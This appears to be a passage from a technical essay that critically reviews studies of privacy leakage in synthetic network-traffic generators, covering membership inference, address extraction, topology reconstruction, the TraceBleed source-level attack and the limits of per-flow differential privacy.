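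These rates aren't directly comparable, because a token is a byte for NetSSM, half a byte for TrafficLLM and a single bit for NetDiffusion. The ten-token threshold is therefore 80, 40 and 10 bits, respectively. NetDiffusion had the lowest threshold but still scored zero, which is odd because ten bits have only 1,024 possible combinations and many should match by chance. The comparison was probably stricter than the definition suggests, so the zero is weak evidence that NetDiffusion is safe.

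The training data that NetSSM copied was mostly addresses. Extraction was most successful at bytes 1 to 9 and 27 to 33. In an ordinary packet, bytes 1 to 12 hold the two hardware addresses and bytes 27 to 34 hold the two internet addresses. Fields with more variable values were harder to extract.

Tran and colleagues therefore also measured address leakage directly. If $T$ is the set of different addresses in the training data and $G$ is the set in the synthetic data, then

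$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|G \cap T|}{|T|} \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{|G \cap T|}{|G|}$$

Suppose the hospital's traffic contains 2,000 addresses, and a generator produces 500 different addresses, of which 400 are real. Coverage is 400/2,000, or 20%, and confidence is 400/500, or 80%. An attacker who picks one of the 500 addresses at random has an 80% chance of picking a real one. A generator with high coverage but low confidence would expose more of the network but mix the real addresses with invented ones.

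For the addresses that sent packets, confidence exceeded 0.8 on four of the five datasets, and coverage exceeded 0.35 on some. NetSSM leaked the most, followed by TrafficLLM and NetShare. Chance can't explain this for ordinary public addresses, because IPv4 has about 4.3 billion possible addresses and a random guess would match one of the hospital's 2,000 about once in two million tries.

However, some of the copied addresses may not be confidential. Many organisations use the same small ranges of addresses for their internal machines, so a generator could get some of those right by luck. Other addresses belong to public services that almost any network contacts. Tran and colleagues didn't count how many of the addresses an outsider could have listed without the synthetic data, so it is unclear how much the copying reveals.

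The generators were more likely to memorise frequent addresses, especially those that appeared more than 1,000 times in the training data. These often belong to important servers or very active clients. Generating twice as much synthetic traffic didn't increase coverage, presumably because the generator mostly repeated addresses it had already produced. By contrast, the attack that solved for a secret column in synthetic tables became much more accurate as the release grew.

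### Measuring properties by distance

Tran and colleagues measured the leakage of header values by comparing the distribution of each value in the real and synthetic traffic, using the earth mover's distance. This is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it moves.

Suppose half of the hospital's packets have a time to live of 64 and half have 128, while the synthetic traffic is split 60% to 40% between those values. Moving 10% of the probability by 64 steps turns one distribution into the other, so the distance is 0.1 × 64 = 6.4. One way to compare different fields is to divide each distance by the width of the field's range. Time to live runs from 0 to 255, so the normalised distance is 6.4/255, or about 0.025. Tran and colleagues treat a smaller distance as a greater leak. The leak reveals a fact about the whole training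 set, such as its mix of operating systems, so this is a form of property inference.

| Header or flow property | NetSSM | TrafficLLM | NetDiffusion | NetShare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to live | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Identification number | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Type of service | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Window size | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 | – |
| Control flags | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
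| Data offset | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Flow size | 0.05 | – | – | 0.13 |
| Packet size | 0.12 | – | 0.14 | 0.28 |

NetSSM has the lowest or joint-lowest distance from the real traffic on every property except data offset. NetShare has the highest distance on most of the properties it produces. The row of figures for TrafficLLM is puzzling, because Tran and colleagues state elsewhere that they couldn't run this test on it, as it generates only the first packet of each flow.

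They conclude that values of 0.10 or less leave a property "highly useful for fingerprinting attacks". They didn't run a fingerprinting attack to check, and a small distance doesn't guarantee that one would work. If they normalised by the width of the range, as in the example, a generator could change the time to live from 64 to 128 in 40% of the packets and still score 0.10. An analyst who used that traffic to estimate how many of the hospital's machines run Windows would be badly wrong.

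The measure also treats each field separately, whereas fingerprinting depends on combinations. Suppose half of the real packets have the Windows 10 values of 128 and 8,192, and half have the Ubuntu values of 64 and 29,200. A generator could pair 128 with 29,200 in half of its packets and 64 with 8,192 in the rest. Each field would have the same distribution as in the real data, so both distances would be zero, but no synthetic packet would match either system.

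The choice of fields also matters. NetSSM closely reproduced the distribution of the identification number, with a distance of 0.08. But Kostas and Kostas list this number among the values that change randomly between sessions, and they advise removing it from device classifiers because a model that relies on it fails on new sessions. Its overall distribution therefore probably reveals little about which devices are present. None of these distances can show whether an individual user's habits are recognisable, because that requires following one source through the traffic.

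Tran and colleagues say they lacked the labels needed to test fingerprinting, but they did have device types for the IoT dataset. They trained a classifier on the synthetic traffic to recognise device types and tested it on real traffic, but only to measure how useful the synthetic data was. An attacker would fingerprint devices in much the same way. The result would count as a leak only if the attacker couldn't train an equally good classifier without the synthetic traffic, for example by buying the same devices and recording their traffic.

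### Rebuilding the map of the network

A network's topology is the pattern of connections between its machines. It can show an attacker which server everything depends on and which machines lead to it. For each dataset, Tran and colleagues made one map of the real traffic and one of the synthetic traffic, drawing a line between the two addresses in each of the 100 pairs that exchanged the most data. They then measured how many addresses and lines the two maps shared.

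Suppose the hospital's real map has five addresses, with a records server connected to three workstations and a printer. If the synthetic map contains four of those addresses and three of the four connections, the overlap is 80% for addresses and 75% for connections.

NetShare reproduced very little of the real network maps. NetSSM's overlap with the real maps reached 0.4 for internet addresses and 0.35 for the connections between them. For hardware addresses, both figures reached 1.0, which means NetSSM reconstructed the map completely. The machines it reproduced were mostly those with many connections, such as routers and central servers.

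A complete overlap may be less serious when the map is small. Tran and colleagues attribute the overlap to the smaller number of hardware addresses, which makes the map easier to memorise. Hardware addresses only work on the local network, and a router replaces them when it passes a packet on. A recording made on one computer may therefore show thousands of internet addresses but only two hardware addresses, those of the computer and its router. A generator that reproduced both addresses and the line between them would score 1.0.

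The two maps also had similar numbers of connections per machine:

| Dataset | Distance for internet addresses | Distance for hardware addresses |
|---|---|---|
| IoT | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Service Recognition | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| VNAT | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| USTC | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| CIC | 0.00 | 0.40 |

These figures again use the earth mover's distance and cover only the machines that appear in both maps, so the near-zero distances for internet addresses apply to less than half of each real map. The figures also have no baseline, and traffic from an unrelated network might produce low distances too, because in many networks a few machines have many connections and most have only one or two.

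### What the membership attack detected

The high membership scores probably owe a lot to how Tran and colleagues divided their data. For each dataset, they:

1. set aside every recording of two traffic types as non-members;
2. divided the recordings of the remaining types in half, and trained the generator on one half;
3. trained the attack to separate the other half, the auxiliary recordings, from the non-members;
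4. tested the attack on the generator's training recordings and the non-members.

In step 3, the researchers labelled the auxiliary recordings as members, although the generator had not been trained on them. The attack was therefore trained without any real members, and its two training groups differed most clearly in the type of traffic.

The attack may therefore have the same flaw as the earlier test whose non-members came from a different hospital. Suppose the generator was trained on recordings of Netflix and Zoom traffic, and the non-members are recordings of Twitch and Facebook traffic. The attack could get a perfect score by recognising which types of traffic the generator was trained on, but it would then wrongly label as a member a new Netflix recording outside the training data.

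This problem is common in studies of language models, where researchers often know roughly what a model trained on but have no random sample of text left out of its training data. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined eight published test datasets with "blind" classifiers, which never consult the model under attack. A blind classifier beat the best published attack on all eight. One dataset took its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best attack found 43.2% of the members, checking whether a text mentioned any date from 2023 onwards found 52.3%, and a classifier based on word counts found 94.7%.

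Das and colleagues found that a gap of only one month between two sets of scientific papers let a blind classifier match the best attack, with a true positive rate of 2.7% against 2.5%. *CheckMIABench* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which developers removed duplicate documents from the training data but not from the held-out data, so the two had different distributions. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports severe differences in most of the recent test datasets it examined, and divides the data at random in its own experiments. The difference between two entire traffic types is much larger than any of these.

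Several of Tran and colleagues' own results fit the suspicion that the attack detected traffic types. The researchers suggest that membership inference did worse on some datasets because the training and non-training traffic were more alike, as we would expect if the attack recognised types. The signal came from the first packet, which includes addresses, and these can indicate the type of traffic because different services use different servers. When the researchers replaced all the addresses with a constant, membership inference success fell by as much as 0.38.

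Doubling the training data also made the attack on NetSSM much more successful. More data usually makes a model memorise each record less, as happened with the diffusion model for tables, but it could help the model learn the patterns shared by a whole type of traffic. This isn't conclusive, because one pass through twice as much data also takes twice as many training steps, and the extra steps may have caused the increase.

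Tran and colleagues could check this with the data they already have by holding back some of the auxiliary recordings from step 3 and running the finished attack on them. If the attack labelled these as members about as often as it did the real training recordings, it would be detecting types.

The tests could also include a control. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats an attack on a "blind" model, trained on entirely different records, and counts only the attack's extra accuracy on the real target. For network traffic, the control generator should train on the auxiliary recordings, so that its training data covers the same types of traffic as the target's. If it trained on unrelated traffic instead, its training data would include none of these types, and the attack's ability to recognise types would still look like membership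 inference.

The attack may still reveal a real leak of another kind. If an attacker can use it to tell that a generator was trained on Netflix traffic, they have inferred a property of the training set. A hospital, for example, might well want to hide which services run on its network. But the result wouldn't show that anyone can identify a particular recording.

NetSSM is vulnerable to membership inference. *Understanding Privacy and Quality Tradeoffs in Synthetic Network Data* (Chu, MacMillan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack with access to the model's internals achieved a precision and recall of at least 0.90 when recordings of the same type were divided at random.

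### The two datasets described as resistant

Tran and colleagues warn that testing only for membership inference can create a false sense of security. They say the USTC and CIC datasets "may not be vulnerable" to this attack but still leak through extraction or memorised addresses, though their figures only partly support this contrast.

The paper reports an AUC of at least 0.80, far above guessing, on four of the five datasets, so at least one of USTC and CIC must be among the four. An attack can have a high AUC and still find almost no members at a false positive rate of 1%, which may be what "resistance" means here. A dataset where this happens would resist confident identification of its members, but not membership inference in general.

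The extraction results are also mixed, because the extraction rate was consistently high on every dataset except CIC. The address results are clearer. Confidence exceeded 0.8 on four of the five datasets, which again must include at least one of USTC and CIC.

If the membership attack mostly detected traffic types, a low score on USTC or CIC means only that it had trouble telling the held-out types from the ones the generator had trained on. A better attack might still easily recognise the individual recordings. These results therefore don't show that a dataset can leak its addresses even when it resists a strong membership attack.

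A generator could leak an address without revealing which recordings it trained on. Suppose the hospital's records server appears in all of its recordings, and the hospital trains a generator on half of them. If the generator reproduces the server's address, an attacker learns something important about the network. But the address doesn't reveal which recordings the generator trained on, because the server is in the other half too. The address is a property of the whole training set, and the earlier proofs show that resistance to membership inference doesn't protect such properties. The finding that generators mostly memorise frequent addresses suggests that many of the leaks are of this kind.

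But if an address appears in only one recording, as a visitor's laptop's might, a generator that reproduces it also reveals that it was trained on that recording. An attacker could test for membership by checking whether the addresses in a recording appear in the synthetic traffic. Tran and colleagues' attack used only the perplexity or reconstruction error, so it may have missed such recordings.

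### Defences that fix one leak and leave another

Tran and colleagues tested five defences on NetSSM, which had leaked the most. Each defence changes the training data, and three of them anonymise addresses. Complete anonymisation replaces every address with the same constant. Pseudonymisation replaces each address with its own random substitute, so the connections between machines stay intact. Truncation sets the last part of each address to zero, which hides individual machines but preserves their local network and, for hardware addresses, the manufacturer.

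The other two add random noise to the header properties in the distance table, with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 or 1, and leave the addresses unchanged.

The table shows how each defence changed the results. Negative numbers are improvements in the three leak columns, and positive numbers are improvements in the last two. A multi-flow recording contains many connections at once, and a single-flow recording contains one. The researchers measured task accuracy only for single flows, by training a classifier on the synthetic data to recognise devices or services.

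| Recording and defence | Membership | Extraction | Property leakage | Fidelity | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-flow, complete anonymisation | −0.03 | −0.43 | +0.02 | −0.15 | – |
| Multi-flow, pseudonyms | −0.18 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.14 | – |
| Multi-flow, truncation | +0.02 | −0.43 | +0.03 | −0.06 | – |
| Multi-flow, noise with ε = 0.1 | +0.07 | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.03 | – |
| Multi-flow, noise with ε = 1 | +0.02 | +0.04 | −0.08 | −0.03 | – |
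| Single-flow, complete anonymisation | −0.38 | −0.91 | +0.11 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Single-flow, pseudonyms | −0.14 | −0.91 | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Single-flow, truncation | −0.23 | −0.91 | +0.04 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Single-flow, noise with ε = 0.1 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Single-flow, noise with ε = 1 | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.05 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Complete anonymisation of single flows showed the sharpest contrast, cutting the membership attack's true positive rate by 0.38 but increasing property leakage by 0.11. With the addresses gone, the generator may have learned the remaining fields more accurately, though Tran and colleagues didn't test this explanation. An auditor who measured only membership would report a large improvement and miss that the synthetic headers matched the hospital's real ones more closely.

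Noise had the opposite effect, reducing property leakage in every case but barely changing the success of membership inference. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on multi-flow recordings, the attack did slightly better. This is consistent with differential privacy, whose guarantee bounds membership inference only if it covers everything the generator learns from a recording. Here the noise covered only some header properties and left the addresses unchanged, so a small $\varepsilon$ for those properties doesn't limit an attack that uses the rest of the packet.

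All three kinds of anonymisation reduced extraction to zero, but with pseudonyms the generator may still be copying its training data. If it memorises a substitute address as thoroughly as it would have memorised the real one, the extraction test finds nothing, because the output no longer matches the original traffic. The real address is safe, but someone who learned which substitute stood for the records server, perhaps because it was by far the busiest machine, could read all of its connections from the output. The table doesn't show this risk because the comparison of defences didn't include topology.

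The fidelity column is limited in a similar way. It measures the distributions of addresses, port numbers and protocols, which the noise didn't alter, so it is unsurprising that fidelity hardly changed. Task accuracy is better evidence that the noise did little harm, since it changed by no more than 0.02 in either direction. But it covers only two tasks, and the noisy data might be much less useful to an engineer who needs realistic packet sizes to test a router.

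### When accuracy counts as leakage

Tran and colleagues measure both fidelity and leakage with the same kind of distance between real and synthetic values. They count a small distance as high fidelity for port numbers but as a leak for time to live. They acknowledge the tension and argue that technical means alone can't resolve it. A generator that reproduces the timing and size of the hospital's traffic is useful for testing an intrusion detector, but an attacker can learn from the same output what normal traffic there looks like.

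Chu and colleagues observe that synthetic data with perfect fidelity would be identical to the original. That is true if fidelity covers every detail, but these distances compare only one field at a time. Suppose the hospital records its traffic for two weeks and trains a generator on the first week. The second week's traffic would probably have almost the same distribution of every header field as the first, even though the two weeks shared no packets. The second week would then appear, by the distance measure, to leak nearly everything about the first.

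A comparison with fresh traffic from the same network would therefore help separate copying from ordinary accuracy. Tran and colleagues could have used their auxiliary recordings for this, but report no such comparison. If the synthetic traffic were consistently closer to the training recordings than the auxiliary recordings were, the generator would probably have overfitted. If it were no closer, its accuracy could come entirely from patterns that last from week to week.

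Those lasting patterns may still be confidential, and checking this requires a comparison with other networks. Suppose the distance between a hospital's synthetic and real window sizes is 0.12. If window sizes at other hospitals are also about 0.12 away from the real ones, an outsider learns almost nothing new about this hospital's machines from the release. If they are 0.45 away, the release has revealed something particular to this hospital, even if the generator hasn't memorised any packets.

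Tran and colleagues recommend that organisations sharing data externally use less detailed generators, such as NetShare or NetDiffusion, anonymise addresses and add noise. They accept that this will make the data less useful. The hospital could limit that loss by deciding what each recipient needs. Someone testing an intrusion detector may need realistic packet sizes and timing but not the addresses of the hospital's servers. A medical device company studying how its pumps communicate needs the pumps' header values, so any defence that hides which pumps the hospital uses would also make the data unfit for that study.

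## Recognising a user's behaviour in synthetic packet traces

Tran and colleagues tested what synthetic traffic reveals about a whole network, but not about one person. A user's traffic has patterns that no single header field contains, such as which services she opens and how quickly she moves between them. If the hospital's generator reproduces the nurse's habits, an attacker who has recorded her laptop's traffic in a café might recognise them in the synthetic traffic, even if the hospital has replaced every address.

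### Why a test on single records can miss a user

Lin, Jain and colleagues introduced DoppelGANger, an early generator of network data, in *Using GANs for Sharing Networked Time Series Data* (2019). It seemed to pass a membership test when trained on Wikipedia traffic, since their attack was right 51% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When they trained it on only 200 records, the attack was right 99.5% of the time, so they advised data owners to use more training data.

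Each record in this test was the series of daily views of one Wikipedia page. The test therefore did not measure the privacy risk to users, who may each contribute many records to a network dataset. Lin and colleagues warned that differential privacy is designed for data with one record per user, and that its guarantee is hard to interpret when several records come from the same person.

A membership attack that barely beats guessing on a single record can be much more accurate about a person who contributed many records. Suppose an attack on the hospital's generator is right about each flow 51% of the time, and the nurse's computer contributed 500 flows. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over those flows would be right about two-thirds of the time. With 5,000 flows, it would be right about 92% of the time.

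Real flows from one user are related, so voting may help less than this. But the relations between flows can also identify the user. Thousands of people use a particular radiology database and thousands listen to a particular radio station, but perhaps only one nurse does both every morning.

Jin and colleagues therefore attack the source as a whole. Their attack, TraceBleed, tests whether any of a source's traffic was in the training data. In practice, a source is an internet address, which may belong to one laptop, a server or an office sharing one connection.

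### How much behaviour real traffic reveals

In website fingerprinting, an attacker sees only the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets and guesses which website they came from. For *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), Song, Mekala and colleagues paid 30 people to browse 20 websites for more than 100 hours in total. They tested nine classifiers on stretches of 5,000 packets, with no marker showing where a visit began.

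When a script did all the browsing, the best classifiers were right about 99% of the time. On human traffic, the best reached 75–80%, but only when trained on traffic from the same people. One classifier fell from 75.6% to 46.8% accuracy when tested on a person absent from its training data. Classifiers trained only on scripted traffic were right less than 10% of the time on human traffic, where guessing gives 5%.

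Song and colleagues improved the results by adding traffic from AI agents, which browsed real websites while playing characters such as a price-sensitive shopper. In a five-site test, this raised one classifier's accuracy on an unseen person from 50.3% to 84.9%. Three defences that disguise traffic patterns weakened the attack but didn't stop it, lowering another classifier's accuracy from 76% to between 59% and 71% in a ten-site test.

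These classifiers recognise websites, not people. But they work less well on people who weren't in the training data, which suggests that individuals browse differently enough to change their traffic. TraceBleed relies on such differences. The results also show that testing an attack on scripted browsing can make it look far more accurate than it would be on human traffic.

### How TraceBleed works

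The attacker starts with reference traffic, which is real traffic from the sources of interest, recorded at another time or place. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Divide the reference traffic into overlapping time windows. Everything that one source sends during a window is a chunk.
2. Group each chunk's packets into flows, and keep only the packet sizes and the gaps between packets.
3. Train a neural network to convert each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that chunks from the same source have similar embeddings and chunks from different sources don't.
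4. Set aside the latest part of the reference traffic during training. Use it to choose the distance threshold that best separates sources that reappear there from sources that don't.
5. For each of the target's chunks, find the nearest chunk in the synthetic traffic. Count it as a match if the distance is below the threshold.
6. Use a statistical test to check whether the target has more matches than expected. If so, answer "in". If it has significantly fewer, answer "out", and otherwise answer "unsure".

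An ordinary classifier would learn to identify the sources in its training data, but it would work poorly when their behaviour changed or a new source appeared. The embedding avoids this problem because it only measures how similar two chunks are.

Suppose the attacker has 40 chunks from the nurse's laptop and would expect half to match by chance. If 29 match, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is about 0.3%, so the attack outputs "in". If 22 match, it outputs "unsure".

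This calculation treats the 40 chunks as independent, but they overlap heavily. Jin and colleagues move the window forward by a tenth of its length each time, so 40 consecutive chunks cover about as much time as five separate windows. With five independent chunks, all five would have to match to reach 95% confidence. The attack's "95% confidence" is probably overstated, but this doesn't affect how often its answers are correct.

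### Recognition in raw traffic

Jin and colleagues first ran the attack on real traffic, with no generator involved. They used recordings from an internet backbone (CAIDA), a Japanese internet provider (MAWI) and a data centre, and two sets of simulated users. Each simulated user preferred up to six of 30 websites, and the researchers assembled the user's traffic from recorded visits to those sites. All the visits in one simulated dataset came from a single location, while the other used reference traffic and target traffic from different places and dates.

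To check that the attack recognised individual sources, each chunk from a source present in both recordings was matched to the nearest chunk in the target traffic. The nearest chunk came from the same source 90% of the time on the backbone and 57% of the time across locations. Recognition across locations was harder because a chunk from another source was on average only 1.25 times as far away as one from the same source.

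The attack also became less successful at recognising sources as the backbone reference traffic got older. The researchers tested traffic from the same day, a month earlier and nine months earlier. They point out that some apparent errors may be correct, since an address may have passed to a different user in the meantime.

The recordings were short, so it is unclear what the attack recognised. The Japanese recording lasts 23 seconds, and the researchers used the final tenth as the target traffic. A large download that continued into that final tenth would look much the same before and after the split, so the attack could match the two parts without learning anything about the user's habits. The results across months and locations are better evidence of lasting behaviour.

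### Scores on synthetic traffic

Jin and colleagues then trained generators on the target traffic and ran the attack on the synthetic traffic they produced. They tested NetShare and RealTabFormer, which is based on the language model GPT-2 and can generate either packets or flows. They also tested NetDPSyn, which adds noise to counts taken from the real traffic and builds artificial records to fit them (Sun, Chen and colleagues, *NETDPSYN*, 2024). Most datasets had nine versions, including three privacy settings each for NetShare and NetDPSyn.

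They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (how often an "in" answer is right) with recall (the share of training sources the attack finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The paper counted a generator as leaking if the attack's F1 exceeded that of a coin toss. This threshold is too low, because an attacker who always answers "in" gets a higher F1 than a coin toss without looking at any data. In the backbone dataset, 26 of the 45 sources were in the training data, so always answering "in" gives a precision of 0.58, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.73. The table shows the same calculation for every dataset.

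| Dataset | Sources in / out | F1, coin toss | F1, always "in" | Generators counted as leaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet backbone | 26 / 19 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 78% |
| Japanese provider | 24 / 38 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 33% |
| Data centre | 45 / 172 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 78% |
| Simulated, one location | 20 / 30 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 11% |
| Simulated, several locations | 15 / 35 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 33% |

On raw backbone traffic, TraceBleed's F1 was 0.84, which is 56% better than a coin toss but only 15% better than always answering "in". For synthetic traffic, some generators in the last column may have scored between the two baselines, in which case their F1 isn't evidence of a leak. The results for RealTabFormer are inconsistent. The researchers say its packet version leaked on every dataset, but also list it among the generators that preserved privacy on simulated traffic.

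Precision is more informative here. If an attacker ignores the data, their expected precision is the share of sources that were in the training data, however often they answer "in". Averaged over the datasets, this share was 38%, while TraceBleed's precision on synthetic traffic was about 58%. Its recall was about 32%, which is 36% lower than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

Suppose an attacker with these average rates tested 100 sources, 38 of which were in the training data. The attacker would label about 21 as training sources, and about 12 of those labels would be correct. The attacker would therefore identify 32% of the training sources and mislabel about 14% of the others, an advantage of roughly 0.18.

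The F1 for these rates is 0.41, slightly below the 0.43 a coin toss would get. So F1 can also miss a leak, because it penalises an attack that rarely predicts "in" but is right more often than chance when it does. The number of generators that beat a coin toss on F1 is therefore a poor guide to how many leak.

The samples are also very small. With 15 sources in the training data, finding one more raises recall by almost seven percentage points. With 19 sources outside the training data, as on the backbone, the lowest false positive rate above zero is about 5%, so the test can't show whether the attack would identify anyone at the 0.1% rate used for LiRA. The researchers also excluded sources with fewer than ten chunks, so the results provide little evidence about people who use the network only occasionally.

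### Who counted as a non-member

The researchers split each of the three recorded datasets by time, not at random. A source counted as "in" the training data if it was still active in the final tenth of the recording, and "out" if it was no longer active by then.

These two groups may differ in ways unrelated to the generator. A busy server is likely to stay active throughout, while a phone may send traffic briefly and stop. A generator trained on the final tenth would produce plenty of busy-server traffic, and TraceBleed might match any busy server to it. The attack would then score well by recognising a type of source, much as the earlier attack on recordings may have recognised types of traffic.

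Checking the nearest chunk in the raw traffic partly answers this concern, because it shows that the attack can recognise individual sources there, though not necessarily in synthetic traffic. The researchers could test whether it recognises them in synthetic traffic by removing a random half of the active sources before training the generator. They could also try to predict who was "in" from the reference traffic alone, for example from how active each source was near the end. If this worked as well as TraceBleed, the synthetic traffic would have added nothing to the attack's accuracy.

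### Releasing more synthetic traffic

Jin and colleagues report that F1 rose by 59% on average when they released ten times as much synthetic traffic. It rose by 83% for generators with differential privacy, about 11 times the increase for those without it, which works out to about 8%.

More data can help the attacker. A small release may contain too few packets from each artificial source to form a chunk, which happened in several of the tests. A larger release also reduces random error, as it did in the linear attack on synthetic tables.

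But TraceBleed's F1 could rise even if the extra traffic revealed nothing. The attack looks for the nearest synthetic chunk, and when there are more chunks, the nearest one tends to be closer for members and non-members alike. With a fixed threshold, the attack will then label more sources "in". On the backbone, labelling 30% of the sources "in" at random would give an F1 of 0.39, and labelling 70% at random would give 0.63, an increase of 60%.

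The researchers could separate the two effects by holding the false positive rate constant and measuring whether the attack found more members as the release grew. They could also choose a new threshold for each release size.

It is still sensible to limit the amount of data released, because a larger release never gives the attacker less to work with. A hospital should run its privacy tests on as much traffic as it plans to publish. If it lets customers use the generator directly, it can't control how much traffic they generate, and Jin and colleagues warn against assuming that direct access is a safe alternative to publishing data. A differential privacy guarantee holds for any amount of output, but only for the unit it protects.

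### Single recordings and differential privacy

Chu and colleagues studied the conventional question of whether a generator was trained on a particular recording. They call this problem "orthogonal" to TraceBleed's because finding one recording is different from finding a user.

The study trained 1,000 generators, including versions of NetShare, NetDiffusion and NetSSM with and without differential privacy. The packet traces came from machines with three operating systems and from three video-calling services, and each contained at most ten packets. The attacker had full access to the models and used shadow models to learn how each type of generator responds to traces it was trained on. Members and non-members came from the same type of traffic, which avoids the main weakness in the earlier membership test.

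| Generator | Precision without differential privacy | False positive rate | Precision with ε = 0.1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetShare | 0.88–0.99 | 0.00–0.20 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.00–0.17 |
| NetDiffusion | 0.49–0.50 | 0.33–0.68 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.31–0.63 |
| NetSSM | 0.90–0.98 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.22–0.61 |

Differential privacy made the attack on NetSSM no better than guessing, even at the weakest setting, an ε of 4. It made almost no difference to the attack on NetShare. The attack on NetDiffusion failed both with and without differential privacy, but Chu and colleagues call that result inconclusive. Most of each image that NetDiffusion trains on is a single fixed colour, so there may have been too little information for the attack to use.

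The researchers conclude that protection depends on how a generator represents traffic and learns from it. The noise interfered with NetSSM's memorisation of byte sequences. They suggest that NetShare instead kept producing a few common values, a failure known as mode collapse, which the noise didn't fix.

Mode collapse can't fully explain the NetShare result, because differential privacy limits every membership attack, whatever the generator's design. In the tests on Google Meet traffic, each recording was a single flow. With $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1, the attack had a recall of 0.91 and a false positive rate of 0.01. At that false positive rate, the earlier inequality limits recall to about 0.011. The NetShare model therefore can't have provided differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for the tested recordings.

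The most likely reason is the training procedure. Chu and colleagues trained NetShare without differential privacy, then continued from that model for ten more passes with noise added. If both stages used the same recordings, as the description suggests, the privacy guarantee covered only the second stage, and the noise couldn't undo what the model had already memorised. NetShare's designers also trained in two stages, but according to Jin and colleagues the first used separate public data. The result is weak evidence that differential privacy is less effective on some architectures, though it is a useful warning about how to apply it.

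The NetSSM result is more encouraging. Its output also remained useful for at least one task, as classifiers trained on it recognised operating systems perfectly at every privacy setting. But the privacy guarantee covers only one short recording at a time, and a user may appear in hundreds of them.

### From one flow to a whole user

Sun and colleagues define a record as one packet or one flow entry, and NetShare's version of differential privacy protects one flow. Under a rule called group privacy, such guarantees weaken for someone who contributes many flows.

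Let $D_0$ be the hospital's traffic with all 500 of the nurse's flows, $D_1$ the traffic with one of them removed, and so on until $D_{500}$ contains none. Each dataset differs from the next by one flow, so the guarantee applies at every step. Leaving out $\delta$ for simplicity,

$$P[M(D_0) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} P[M(D_1) \in S] \le e^{2\varepsilon} P[M(D_2) \in S] \le \dots \le e^{500\varepsilon} P[M(D_{500}) \in S]$$

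If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 per flow, it is 50 for the nurse. One flow can change the probability of an output by at most about 11%, but her presence could change it by a factor of up to $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. This bound is too loose to rule out anything in practice, and including $\delta$ loosens it further.

The noise has to hide a much larger effect when it protects a user rather than a single flow. Suppose the hospital publishes the number of flows to a radiology database, adding random noise with a standard deviation of ten. Nobody could tell whether any one flow was in the data. But if all 500 of the nurse's flows went to that database, removing them would change the count by 50 times the typical noise.

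A weak guarantee doesn't prove that a user is exposed. NetDPSyn with an $\varepsilon$ of 2 per packet gives almost no formal protection to a source with thousands of packets, yet TraceBleed's F1 against it was below that of a coin toss on every dataset. The noise may have hidden the sources' behaviour from this attack, but the guarantee is too weak to rule out a better attack succeeding.

Applying differential privacy to each flow did not reliably stop TraceBleed. On average across the tests, it lowered the attack's F1 by 25% and worsened fidelity by 46%. For NetShare on the backbone traces, an $\varepsilon$ of 7 per flow worsened fidelity by 29% and raised the attack's score by 4%. These results don't contradict the differential privacy guarantee, because it covers flows and the attack targets sources.

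### The cost of protecting each source

The obvious remedy is to make the source the unit of privacy. Jin and colleagues tried this by training NetShare on all the traffic from each source together, with an $\varepsilon$ of 7 per source. The output was useless for most purposes:

| Backbone traffic | Longest flow, in packets | Average flow, in packets |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 3,444 | 4.78 |
| NetShare, trained by flow | 778 | 3.35 |
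| NetShare, trained by source with differential privacy | 1 | 1.00 |

They also report that fidelity fell by 81%, but it is unclear how much of this was due to differential privacy. In their discussion, they attribute the fall to the private version, but in the caption of the graph they attribute it to the switch to training by source. They left the private version out of the graph because its flows were too short. NetShare was designed to learn one flow at a time, so the switch may have caused much of the fall before they added any noise.

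The experiment therefore shows only that this way of protecting sources fails. The hospital could keep a generator that produces single flows and limit how many flows each source contributes to training. With at most 20 flows per source and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 per flow, each source would have a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 2$. This limit would discard most of the traffic from the busiest machines, which may be exactly what an engineer wants to study. Whether the remaining data would be good enough depends on the use, and the limit would do less damage to a dataset with many sources than to one with a few dozen.

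### A new attack or a larger unit

TraceBleed infers whether a source was in the training data. It resembles fingerprinting because it recognises the source by its behaviour, but Jin and colleagues describe it as source-level membership inference. In Salem and colleagues' terms, it is user-level membership inference.

The argument that membership inference sets an upper limit on worse attacks applies only to the unit tested, so TraceBleed doesn't refute it. A sound test on single flows can still reveal little about a user's risk.

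None of these studies provides the best example, which would be a generator that resisted a strong attack on single flows but exposed the users behind them. The Wikipedia test and TraceBleed used different generators and data. NetShare also failed the test on single recordings. The private version of NetSSM passed that test, but nobody has run TraceBleed on it. The natural next step would be to do so, with recordings longer than ten packets and several from each user.

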